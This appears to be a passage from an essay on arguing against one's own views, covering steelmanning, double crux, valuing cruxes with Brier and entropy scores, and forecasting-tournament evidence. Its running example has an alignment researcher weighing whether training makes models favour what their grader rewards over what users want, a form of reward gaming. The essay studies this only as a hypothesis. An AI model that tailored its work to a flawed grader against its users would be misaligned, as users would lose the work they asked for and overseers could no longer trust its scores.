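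Some of the benefit may come from the wording of the task. The dialogue instructions described the commentators as evenly matched experts and asked for the best-argued debate the student could write, while the essay instructions told students only to consider the candidates' merits. Zavala and Kuhn add that students may have found the dialogue more novel and engaging.

Even if the dialogue caused all of the improvement, the students didn't necessarily choose the better mayor, because there was no correct choice and the television script was one-sided advocacy. The students who had argued both sides made fewer unsupported claims for their own candidate and criticised the other one more. A researcher who plays steelman solitaire could likewise get better at defending a wrong conclusion.

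People may not need to write the dialogue themselves. Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024), in *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse*, stopped people in parks and outside coffee shops and asked what should happen to young people brought to the United States illegally as children. All the participants in the analysis thought these young people should be allowed to stay. Beforehand, 35 participants had watched two actors argue about illegal immigration, and another 35 had watched the same actors make the same points in separate speeches. In explaining their view, 46% of those who had watched the argument discussed both staying and leaving, compared with 29% of those who had watched the speeches. With groups this small, that difference alone could be chance. But 20% of those who had watched the argument weighed opposing reasons directly against each other, compared with 6% of those who had watched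 the speeches and 4% of people who had watched nothing.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that questioning one's own view is enough. Among the people who had watched nothing, 25% of those who explained their position straight away discussed both options. Only 4% did so among those who first answered questions about how far their position went, such as whether the young people's parents and grandparents should be allowed to stay too. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency, but such questions are meant to have the opposite effect.

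Students need some prompting to consider other views. *Argumentative Reasoning*, a 2025 review, reports that they strongly tend to write only about the position they favour. One theory holds that people naturally favour their own side when they reason alone.

Arguing for the other side can also change a person's mind without giving her better reasons to change it. In two studies from *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001), people argued for a position and then reported their own attitude. When they argued against their own view, they persuaded themselves more if they believed that a minority, rather than a majority, supported the position they were arguing for. Yet the arguments they wrote did not differ in number or kind, so the difference in persuasion came from something other than the arguments.

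### The researcher's steelman

The alignment researcher returns to her original 30% and tries to make the case for someone who thinks the claim about graders is nearly certain to be true. She writes:

> Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so it favours the grader whenever the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. Such cases may be rare, but graders contain mistakes, and a model that makes millions of attempts will meet many of them. Cases where the grader rewards what the user wants favour neither, so they don't offset this pressure. The longer training lasts, the more often the model will follow the grader over the user.

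This argument is better than the only reason she had found for believing the claim, which was that playing to the grader raises a model's score on almost any task. It also answers her objection that training seldom forces the model to choose, because even rare cases add up. She finds it persuasive and wonders how much to change her view.

She can begin by asking how surprising it is that she managed to write it. If she could have written an equally persuasive paragraph whether or not the claim was true, then having written it tells her nothing. Suppose she thinks she would have managed it 90% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. At 30%, her odds are 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies them by the ratio of those two figures:

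(3/7) × (0.9/0.8) = 27/56,

which is a probability of 27/83, or about 33%. To reach her threshold of 50%, she would need a ratio of 7/3. That would mean that if the claim were false, she would have managed such a paragraph only about 39% of the time. Few people who write well could say that about themselves. She should move further only if the paragraph contains a fact or an inference that she had overlooked, and then the size of the move depends on how good that point is.

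She then asks a colleague who gives the claim 95% whether he would sign the paragraph. He wouldn't. He agrees that the pressure runs in one direction, but he doubts that it is strong, and he is confident for a different reason. A model can side with its grader only if it works out what the grader rewards. In the earlier example of odd and even numbers, a version from early in training might not notice the stray data about the grader or understand what it meant. Later versions are more capable, so they will notice it more often, and the count will go up even if the model's inclination to please its grader never changes.

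Her steelman may still be a good argument, and it is worth considering whether or not anyone holds it. But she would have misunderstood her colleague by relying on it. If she had found that graders rarely contain mistakes, she would have thought she had refuted him, while he would have been as confident as before.

His reason also reveals a problem with her claim. She meant it as a test of whether training pushes models to tailor their work to the grader, because her project is worth a year only if it does. If he is right, the claim could be true only because later versions are better at spotting clues. His argument might raise her estimate above 50% without giving her a reason to take up the project.

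## Finding the belief on which a conclusion turns

The alignment researcher's colleague is nearly certain of the claim because he believes that later versions of a model are better at working out what their grader rewards. If he stopped believing this, he would lose most of his confidence. His belief is a crux, meaning that changing his mind about it would change his conclusion.

Many of the reasons people give are not cruxes. Suppose a parent favours school uniforms because she thinks they are cheap and reduce bullying, but would still favour them after learning that they are expensive. The price is then not a crux, and arguing about it would not change her mind. If she would give up on uniforms after learning that they have no effect on bullying, her crux is the belief that they reduce it.

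### The double crux method

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning at workshops. In 2016 one of its instructors, Duncan Sabien, published an explanation of its method for two people who disagree. They look for a double crux, a belief on which they take opposite sides and on which both their conclusions depend. In Sabien's example, one person wants middle-school students to wear uniforms because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The other opposes uniforms and thinks this benefit is a fantasy. If each would change their mind about uniforms on learning that the other was right about the benefit, they have found a double crux.

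The method has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete. "Should Steve have said hello yesterday?" is easier to settle than "Should Steve be more sociable?", and a choice between actions is easier than a choice between principles.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes and then compare lists, or they can take turns saying what would make them give up a claim.
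4. Test the candidate. Each person imagines that it is true, then that it is false, and watches for any reluctance to change the conclusion.
5. Repeat, until they reach something that research or an experiment could settle.

Sabien considers the search successful once both people agree that schools should require uniforms if uniforms hide class differences, and shouldn't if they don't. They still disagree, but they now agree on what evidence would settle the matter. The method assumes that they are curious, trust each other's good faith and can admit they might be wrong.

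### Looking for one's own cruxes

A person can do much of this alone. She lists the claims that could change her mind, imagines that each one she believes is false and each one she doubts is true, and asks each time whether she would still hold her conclusion. She then picks a claim that she can check.

CFAR suggests that people who can't say why they believe something describe the future they expect instead. A supporter of school uniforms might picture the better school that would result and notice that she is mostly picturing less bullying. CFAR also suggests making a bold claim, such as that uniforms would halve bullying, and seeing whether she still believes it after saying it aloud.

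People who write about AI risk already publish their own cruxes. The Unjournal's *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer* lists about 39 posts from two online forums, dated April 2024 to April 2026. Each post contains a crux, an account of what would change the author's mind, or an open question that blocks further research.

CFAR also teaches "internal double crux", which has a similar name but a different purpose. It is for someone with conflicting motives, such as wanting to finish a paper and dreading opening the file. The person treats the motives as two people who disagree and lets each make its case. The alignment researcher has no such conflict; she wants to know whether a claim is true.

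She writes down three questions whose answers might change her 30%:

- Does the model represent its grader's wishes separately from its users'?
- Does the training run include tasks other than programming?
- Does the model really care about its score?

The first question comes from one of her original doubts, that a model can learn high-scoring habits without representing a grader. Her estimate changes a lot when she imagines different answers to this question, but hardly changes when she does the same for the second. The third might matter, but she can't think of an observation that would settle it, so she crosses it out.

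### Putting numbers on a crux

Let C be "the model represents its grader's wishes separately from its users'". The researcher gives C a probability of 50%. If C is true, she thinks there is a 50% chance that later versions side with their grader more often, and if C is false, a 10% chance. Together these give her original estimate:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

Learning whether C is true would therefore move her estimate by 20 points, up to 50% or down to 10%. At 50% she would reach her threshold and take up the project on graders. Learning whether the run includes other kinds of task would move her estimate by only 2 points, to 32% or 28%. She would turn the project down either way, so this question is a consideration but not a crux.

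She can compare the two questions using the Brier score. If she gives C a probability of *q*, and her estimate would become *p*₁ if C is true and *p*₀ if it is false, then learning the answer improves her expected score by

*q*(1 − *q*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

For C this is 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04, which lowers her expected score from 0.21 to 0.17. For the question about tasks, if she thinks both answers are equally likely, it is 0.25 × 0.04² = 0.0004. Settling C would move her estimate ten times as far and lower her expected score by a hundred times as much.

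The formula also shows why dramatic evidence may not be worth waiting for. Suppose a developer's announcement would raise her estimate to 90%, but she sees only a 1% chance of it. The announcement's expected benefit is about 0.0036, less than a tenth of C's, although it would move her estimate three times as far.

If one answer about C would raise her estimate, the other has to lower it. Suppose she said that her estimate would rise to 50% if C were true but stay at 30% if C were false. If she thinks C is 50% likely, her estimate today would have to be 40%, not 30%. If she can't imagine lowering her estimate, she should doubt that she has found a crux.

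Even a real crux may be of little use if she can't check it reliably. She might test C by showing the model cases where its grader and its user want different things and asking it to predict what each would prefer. Suppose this test gives the right answer 80% of the time. A positive result would raise her confidence in C to 80% and her estimate to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. A negative result would lower her estimate to 18%. Neither would change her choice of project, so the test isn't worth running for that purpose unless she can make it more reliable or combine it with other evidence.

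### Beliefs that rest on many considerations

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, objected that careful people's beliefs on difficult subjects seldom have cruxes, because they usually rest on many considerations, none decisive. For example, an atheist who comes to think that the existence of evil is no argument against God may remain an atheist for other reasons.

The researcher could be in this position too. Suppose her 30% depended on ten independent questions, each of which could move it up or down by 2 percentage points. She would reach 50% only if all ten answers favoured the claim. If each were equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand. No single finding would change her plans, and looking for a crux would only tempt her to exaggerate the importance of one of the ten.

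Double cruxes should be rarer still, because both people need a crux and it has to be the same one. Even a shared crux can move two people by very different amounts. The colleague who gives the claim 95% might have the following probabilities, which are as invented as hers:

| | Researcher | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of C | 50% | 95% |
| Probability of the claim if C is true | 50% | 99% |
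| Probability of the claim if C is false | 10% | 19% |
| Probability of the claim now | 30% | 95% |

They would end up only 9 points apart if they learned that C was false, but would still be 49 points apart if they learned that it was true. People may also need answers to different questions, as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found for a worried group and a sceptical one. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people often disagree because they see the world differently, so a question that matters to one of them may seem irrelevant to the other.

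Lewis also proposed a numerical check. If someone would abandon a conclusion whenever its crux was false, she can't consistently be more confident in the conclusion than in the crux. Suppose she is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, and says her crux is that it would cause a recession, which she thinks 60% likely. She thinks there is a 40% chance of no recession, so she should be at most 60% sure that the tax rise would be bad. Lewis offered to bet that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would fail this check.

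In the discussion under the post, Sabien of CFAR argued that most people usually rely on one main consideration instead of carefully weighing many, and often add the others after they have made up their minds. If so, the method should help careless reasoners more than careful ones.

Eli Tyre, who had been developing the method, argued that many separate reasons can depend on one assumption. Someone might believe that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in science. All these reasons would become irrelevant if she learned that she was on the moon. Tyre recalled a disagreement about open borders in which one person was surprised to hear that the other expected almost no increase in immigration. They settled the point with published statistics and a rough calculation.

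Others at CFAR treated cruxes as a matter of degree and advised looking for the consideration that would change one's estimate most. Lewis did not object to that advice but thought it amounted to "look for key considerations" and didn't need a new word. He recommended what he had seen very good philosophers do. Each person names their strongest considerations, and they start by discussing the ones most likely to change someone's confidence, switching to a different consideration when it looks more promising.

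This dispute matters less to someone working alone, who only needs to know which of her uncertain beliefs would change her conclusion most if she resolved it. That belief doesn't have to be decisive or shared by anyone else, and she can find it with the calculation for C whether or not she calls it a crux. If it would move her by only 2 points, she should stop looking for a decisive experiment.

### When the stated crux is not the real one

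People sometimes concede the belief they called their crux and keep their conclusion anyway. Sabien accepts that this can happen in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook. A supporter of school dress codes might say they reduce distraction and soften class differences, then see good evidence that they do neither and realize she had other reasons all along. In an argument, she may also hide her real crux in a long list of reasons so that her opponent wastes time on the rest. Someone working alone has no opponent to mislead, but she may still not know her own reasons.

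A commenter on the chapter suggested that students might also invent a crux to please an impressive teacher and come to believe in it, and that the teacher would count this as a success. A commenter from CFAR agreed that this was plausible but had tried to allow for it, partly by watching what happened when evidence on a supposed crux arrived. Sometimes the evidence had not changed that commenter's own mind as expected.

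There is some evidence that language models have a similar problem. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, using the same collection of scouting reports. They counted a factual question as a crux if two forecasts took different sides on it and the answer could have changed the prediction. They also asked the model to predict the cruxes without showing it any of these forecasts.

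The team grouped cruxes that meant the same thing, and 13.4% of the groups contained both a predicted crux and an actual one. Randomly shuffling the labels "predicted" and "actual" would have given 39.2%. The predictions were worse than chance because they tended to be about different things from the actual cruxes. Before one game, the model expected free throws to matter, but the forecasts differed on whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by only about a third.

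These results may not apply to people, and an assumption shared by all nine forecasts didn't count as a crux, even if the prediction would not have held without it. But the researcher could adapt the method by writing out her reasoning afresh on several days, without looking at the earlier versions, and seeing which assumptions differ between her high and low estimates.

Before she checks C, she can also write down that she will move to 50% or 10%. If she then learns that C is true and is still at 30%, either C was never her crux or she is refusing to change her mind. She would know that she had left out a reason, though she would still have to find it.

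### How little testing there is

Sabien writes in the handbook that the double crux method "has yet to receive formal study". CFAR did collect some figures at its workshops, and a staff member posted them in the discussion of Lewis's objection. Pairs of participants had about twenty minutes to find a disagreement and try the method. Of 124 participants, 49% said they had found a double crux. All participants together rated the value of the conversation at 7.82 out of 10 on average, with an average of 8.08 among those who had found a double crux and 7.56 among those who hadn't.

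The difference of about half a point is small, and people who get on well may both enjoy the conversation more and find a double crux more easily. People who found no double crux also gave high ratings, which suggests that much of the value came from something else. Lewis pointed out that participants who paid to attend and enjoyed the company also have reasons to rate a workshop generously. None of the figures measure whether anyone's conclusions became more accurate.

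CFAR also made one informal comparison, in which instructors taught the method to half of a workshop while Sabien discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The first half then did noticeably better at resolving disagreements, according to Sabien, who gave no figures. But nobody had told the second half to turn their disagreements into specific predictions, and that advice alone might explain the difference.

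Estimates of how often double cruxes exist vary widely. *Training regime day 9 double crux* reports that CFAR instructors said they had always found one when they looked, though it sometimes took five hours. The CFAR commenter on Sabien's chapter thought that a true double crux turned up about 5% of the time, and that one person's belief had a single main crux perhaps a third of the time. The instructors and the commenter probably used different standards, and none of their numbers come from a controlled study.

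The workshop figures all concern pairs of people, so they can't show whether looking for cruxes by oneself is useful. No experiment seems to have measured whether doing so makes people's conclusions more accurate.

### Scoring cruxes by how far they move a forecast

Forecasting researchers have made more progress on measuring how good a proposed crux is. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts) for *Conditional Trees*. They asked each person for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then asked which plausible earlier events would substantially change that probability. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

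Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their views. The team combined these estimates into a score called the value of information, so an event that would change their views a lot but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites.

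The scores were still low. The best question reached 6.34% of the maximum possible, and the fourth best only 1.59%. This is roughly what we would expect if Lewis is right that beliefs on difficult subjects rest on many considerations. But most of the questions came from experts who were highly concerned about AI, while the people scoring them were relatively sceptical, so the questions were mostly other people's cruxes. The scores also depend on forecasters correctly predicting how they would react to the answers, which the team suggests checking once questions begin to resolve in 2030.

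Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measured actual changes instead, using prices from a prediction market, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability. Their score uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The value of a crux is the amount by which learning the answer is expected to reduce entropy:

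*V* = *H*(*p*) − *qH*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)*H*(*p*₀).

For the researcher's C, this score is 0.881 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.469, or about 0.147 bits. For the question about tasks, it is about 0.0014 bits, so C is roughly a hundred times as valuable by this score too.

A market reveals only how the price moved after the answer that actually came, never how it would have moved after the other. Dai and colleagues therefore score the observed move from *p* to *p*′ as

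*p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))

and average over many questions. In the researcher's case, this gives 0.126 bits if C is true and 0.168 if it is false. The average is 0.147, the same as *V*.

Eight language models each proposed one crux for each of 293 market questions. The best model scored 0.016 bits on average, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random and 0.129 for picking the best moment in hindsight. Only three models did significantly better than random timing. These scores are rough because prices also move for reasons unrelated to a crux.

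The exact wording of a crux made a surprising difference to its score. One market concerned whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. One model's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved when police arrested two men, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The second scored 0.002 bits because formal charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted.

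The researcher's wording needs the same care. Learning that C was true would make her more confident in the claim, but it wouldn't tell her whether her colleague's explanation was right. A more useful question for her decision about the project would be whether, when an early version and a late version have both recognized what the grader rewards, the late version chooses it more often.

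## What forecasting tournaments show about self-critical forecasters

Most of the experiments so far gave people a few minutes with an unfamiliar question, such as the date of a historical event or the merits of a password policy. Forecasting tournaments are closer to research judgment, because people work for months on questions whose answers nobody can look up. Once events settle the answers, the organisers can see who was right and how those people reasoned.

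### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to predict world events. One was the Good Judgment Project, co-founded by Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The project ran four rounds of forecasting, each lasting most of a year, between September 2011 and May 2015.

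Every year, forecasters chose from a list of 100 to 150 questions that intelligence agencies considered important, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The forecasters were volunteers from professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and blogs. About two-thirds had some postgraduate education, and more than four in five were men. They received up to $250 a year for taking part, regardless of their accuracy.

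The project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams of about 15. After each year, it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them on elite teams.

The project used Brier's original score, so always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, not 0.25. It scored people for every day a question was open and carried their latest forecast forward until they changed it. Since people could choose easy questions, the researchers mostly compared each person's score with others' scores on the same question.

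### What the training contained

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared trained and untrained forecasters in all four years of a forecasting tournament. The training never took more than an hour.

| Year and training | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario course | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
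| 2, both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, expanded course | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, expanded course | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Their summary puts the improvement at 6 to 11%, although the second year's figure was 12%. These are large gains for an hour's work, but little of that hour was about disagreeing with oneself. The expanded course taught ten principles:

- find comparison classes, meaning similar past cases;
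- hunt for the right information;
- adjust forecasts when new evidence appears;
- use mathematical and statistical models;
- do a post-mortem on past forecasts;
- select the right questions to answer;
- know who holds power and what they want;
- know the norms and rules of institutions;
- let other perspectives inform the forecast;
- allow for wildcards, such as accidents.

Only the advice about other perspectives is clearly advice to challenge one's own view. In the post-mortem, people criticise forecasts whose outcomes are already known, and thinking about wildcards is a little like doing a premortem.

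The two first-year courses make a better test. The scenario course taught people to question their views, examine several assumptions, and imagine the best and worst cases. It also taught them to make their probabilities add up properly, which may have prevented the inflated totals seen in Tetlock's earlier scenario exercises. The probability course covered comparison classes, historical trends, averaging and mathematical models. Both courses warned about common biases.

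People who took the scenario course did better than untrained people, which is the best evidence from the tournament that questioning one's own assumptions helps. But people who took the probability course improved just as much with far less self-questioning. Perhaps both sets of advice work equally well, or perhaps the benefit came from something the courses shared, such as warnings about bias or encouragement to take probabilities seriously.

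In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used in an explanation. Only three principles had a statistically significant relation to accuracy. Forecasts whose explanations used comparison classes were more accurate, while those that used other perspectives or post-mortems were less accurate. Chang and colleagues point out that people usually do a post-mortem after a bad forecast. People may likewise turn to other perspectives when they are struggling, so the result doesn't show that considering them makes forecasts less accurate.

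The boxes forecasters ticked are also a poor record of how they thought. A later study used a computer to detect comparison classes in the forecasters' explanations, and the results correlated at only 0.29 with the ticked boxes. Chang and colleagues say it would be premature to conclude that only comparison classes matter, and ask for studies that test each principle separately.

### Open-mindedness as a predictor

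If self-criticism improves forecasting, people who are more willing to question their beliefs should forecast better. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, tested this on 743 people who had taken part in the first two years of the tournament, leaving out the superforecasters. They asked people how far they agreed with seven statements measuring "actively open-minded thinking", a tendency to weigh evidence without favouring what one already believes.

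| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.10 is very weak. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more open-minded of two randomly chosen forecasters will be more accurate about 53% of the time. When Mellers and colleagues took intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork into account, open-mindedness no longer made a significant difference. A small effect appeared in a more elaborate model that also included effort. Chang and colleagues found no significant effect in any of the four years.

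But this is weak evidence against self-criticism. The average score for open-mindedness was 5.9 out of 7, so there were few closed-minded people for comparison. And someone can agree that people should consider evidence against their beliefs without doing it themselves.

### What accurate forecasters write

The explanations people wrote are more direct evidence of how they reasoned. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to score these explanations from 1 to 7 on two kinds of complexity. Dialectical complexity, which the researchers describe as more "howevers", is high when a writer weighs competing views against each other. Elaborative complexity, which they describe as more "moreovers", is high when a writer gives many reasons for the same view.

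One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019. A forecaster wrote that the country had no fear of testing missiles and would probably do it again, an explanation that scored 1.5 for overall complexity. Another forecaster thought North Korea might want attention, as in 2017, but that too much could cause trouble with China, and judged a launch possible but not very likely. This explanation scored 4.

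The researchers also trained a program to recognise comparison classes, using 200 explanations they had labelled. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with one researcher's ratings of more than 300 other explanations.

They then averaged each person's scores and compared the average with that person's accuracy. The first dataset covered 485 people recruited online for a 2019 tournament, and the second came from the Good Judgment Project.

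| Feature of the explanations | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 tournament | Correlation with accuracy, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Better forecasters weighed clashing views more (dialectical complexity). In the 2019 data, giving more reasons for one's own side (elaborative complexity) was a weaker sign of accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.11. Length had a correlation of 0.12 with accuracy and was closely related to dialectical complexity, since discussing two views takes more words than discussing one. But length can't explain the whole result. If length and dialectical complexity correlated at 0.7, dialectical complexity would still have a correlation of about 0.16 with accuracy among people who wrote equally long explanations.

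### Whether the self-criticism causes the accuracy

Good forecasters argue with themselves more than bad ones do, at least in their writing. But bad forecasters wouldn't necessarily improve by copying them, because some other trait could explain both the self-criticism and the accuracy.

Intelligence could explain both the accuracy and the balanced explanations, because intelligent people forecast better and may also find it easier to see and write about both sides of a question. The correlations between explanations and accuracy are not adjusted for intelligence.

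Effort is another possible cause. In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, the superforecasters whose explanations Karvetski and colleagues analysed averaged 63 questions each and 83 words per explanation, while trained people working alone averaged 31 questions and 46 words. Someone who spends an evening reading about North Korea will probably find arguments on both sides and also make a better forecast. In that case, the reading improved the forecast, and the "howevers" in the explanation are only a sign of the reading.

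Random assignment deals with these problems only for the courses and teams to which the project assigned people, so the comparisons show the effect of a whole course or a team. The project did not assign anyone to argue against their own forecasts while others spent the same time on something else.

Even the benefit of training is a little uncertain, because the researchers analysed only people who had forecast on more than 30 questions in a year. The first-year groups started at roughly the same size, but the analysis included 152 untrained people, 119 who took the probability course and 113 who took the scenario course. If the courses led less committed people to quit, the ones who remained would look better even if they had learned nothing. This probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because training helped in every year.

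Training changed what people wrote only slightly. For explanations of the same length, it was associated with an increase of 0.04 points in dialectical complexity on the seven-point scale, and working in a team was associated with an increase of 0.08. Increases this small make it doubtful that people forecast better mainly because they had begun to weigh opposing views.

A further experiment in the fourth year tested what happens when people have a reason to make their explanations look good. Some forecasters were told they would be judged on how well their explanations followed the training, and others on both their explanations and their accuracy. The table shows the results for trained people working alone. Accuracy is in standard deviations above the average forecaster, so higher is better.

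| Condition | Words per explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 | 0.01 |
| Judged on explanations | 62 | 0.00 |
| Judged on explanations and accuracy | 58 | 0.09 |

People who knew they would be judged only on their explanations wrote a third more and forecast no better. Karvetski and colleagues estimated that this kind of accountability had a small positive effect across all four years and including teams, less than half that of training. Most of the guidelines weren't about self-criticism, so this isn't a direct test of arguing with oneself. But it shows that people can produce more of the reasoning typical of good forecasters without forecasting better.

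### Less noise

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), the project's first major report on the training, said that the training had corrected people's biases, which self-criticism is also supposed to do. A later analysis reached a different conclusion.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used a statistical model to separate three ways a forecaster can improve: reducing bias, finding more useful information, and reducing noise, meaning variation in her forecasts unrelated to what will happen. According to slides on the research from the business school INSEAD (2023), training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together improved all three. According to Good Judgment's *Want better forecasting?*, lower noise was also the superforecasters' greatest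 advantage over ordinary forecasters, though they had less bias and better information too.

Noise can make even an unbiased forecaster much less accurate. Suppose 30% of claims of some kind are true. A forecaster who always says 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, on the scale from 0 to 1. Another says 10% on her confident days and 50% on her doubtful days, for reasons unrelated to the claims. Her average forecast is also 30%, but her expected score is worse, at 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time.

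Arguing with oneself could reduce this kind of noise or add to it. A forecaster who goes through the same questions before every forecast may become more consistent. But if she moves her estimate by 20 points whenever she happens to think of a striking objection, her forecasts will depend on what came to mind that day. The tournament results suggest that following a fixed routine helps more than coming up with clever objections.

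### Forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years

The questions in the first two years of the project stayed open for 109 days on average, and none for much more than a year. Forecasters got their scores throughout, so they could learn from their mistakes. Many questions about AI alignment have much longer horizons and offer no such feedback.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) reports one of the few tests of longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 people estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change or regions secede. The last forecasts could be scored in 2022. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

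| Topic and years ahead | Non-experts | Experts | Always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event happened. The comparison was demanding because the researchers calculated the base rates afterwards, so no forecaster could have known them. All the scores are low because the events were rare. Someone who gave every country a 0% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years would have scored 0.12.

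Accuracy declined with time on both topics, but error grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Experts did better than non-experts only on nuclear weapons. For countries that did become declared nuclear powers within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72% and non-experts 52%. For the others, the figures were 9% and 13%. So the experts were better at distinguishing the countries that would become declared nuclear powers from those that wouldn't, and weren't just giving every country a higher probability.

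Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons because the science behind building a bomb is much better defined than the causes of border changes. If so, this is discouraging for alignment researchers, who have no such science. But the evidence is thin. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, there were 15 nuclear experts, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of predicting them.

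In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13%. The experts scored better because there was no war, and would have scored worse if there had been one. Nobody can tell from a single run of history which group estimated the risk better.

The study did not measure how self-critical the forecasters were, so it can't show whether self-criticism helps with 25-year forecasts. But it does suggest a check that forecasters can do alone. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance of happening within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. People who started with at least 10% mostly raised their later estimates by less than this calculation implies, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which may be wrong for a fast-moving technology, but a forecaster who departs from it should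 be able to explain why.

### Base rates, teams, averaging and updating

Self-criticism takes time that a forecaster could spend on other methods, so it has to be judged against them.

The simplest alternative to arguing with oneself is to look up a base rate. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Chang and colleagues calculate that only about 13% of the world's countries, and 17% of those in the Middle East, had such weapons. Evidence about Iraq itself could have justified a much higher figure, but starting from 17% would have made the analysts ask whether their evidence was that strong. Chang and colleagues found no record that anyone had considered a base rate.

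The tournament data don't show that base rates work better than self-criticism. Using comparison classes and dialectical complexity had similar correlations with accuracy, and ability or effort could explain both correlations. When the project randomly assigned people to courses, those taught to use base rates did no better than those taught to question their assumptions. The main advantage of a base rate is that it adds facts from outside the forecaster's own thinking.

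The evidence for teamwork is stronger. The project assigned people to teams at random, and Karvetski and colleagues estimate that teamwork improved accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, twice as much as training did. Team members argued about the evidence, but they also shared news articles and had a reason not to let each other down. The result supports arguing with other people more than arguing with oneself.

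Averaging is also most useful when it includes other people's forecasts. In the long-range study, a group's average forecast beat most of its members' own forecasts at every horizon, and averaging helped most at 25 years. But Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so it does little to correct a shared bias like the one in the casino guesses.

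Frequent updating correlated more strongly with accuracy than anything else Mellers and colleagues measured, but the effect disappeared when they looked only at each person's first forecast on a question. Frequent updaters did well largely because they followed the news, and a forecast updated the day before an election is easier to get right than one made three months earlier. Updating can't do much for questions that get no news.

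The alignment researcher, with her 30% estimate, is in that position until somebody runs an experiment. She can average her colleagues' estimates, and she can look for a base rate, such as how often a suspected side effect of training has grown as training went on. Suppose she finds 12 published cases and the side effect grew in eight of them, or 67%, well above her threshold of 50%. But researchers who find nothing often don't publish. If her colleagues tell her about 13 more experiments in which nothing grew, the base rate falls to eight in 25, or 32%, which is close to her original estimate. She could have spent the afternoon thinking of objections to the 67% without ever learning about those 13 experiments.

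## Asking a language model to argue both sides

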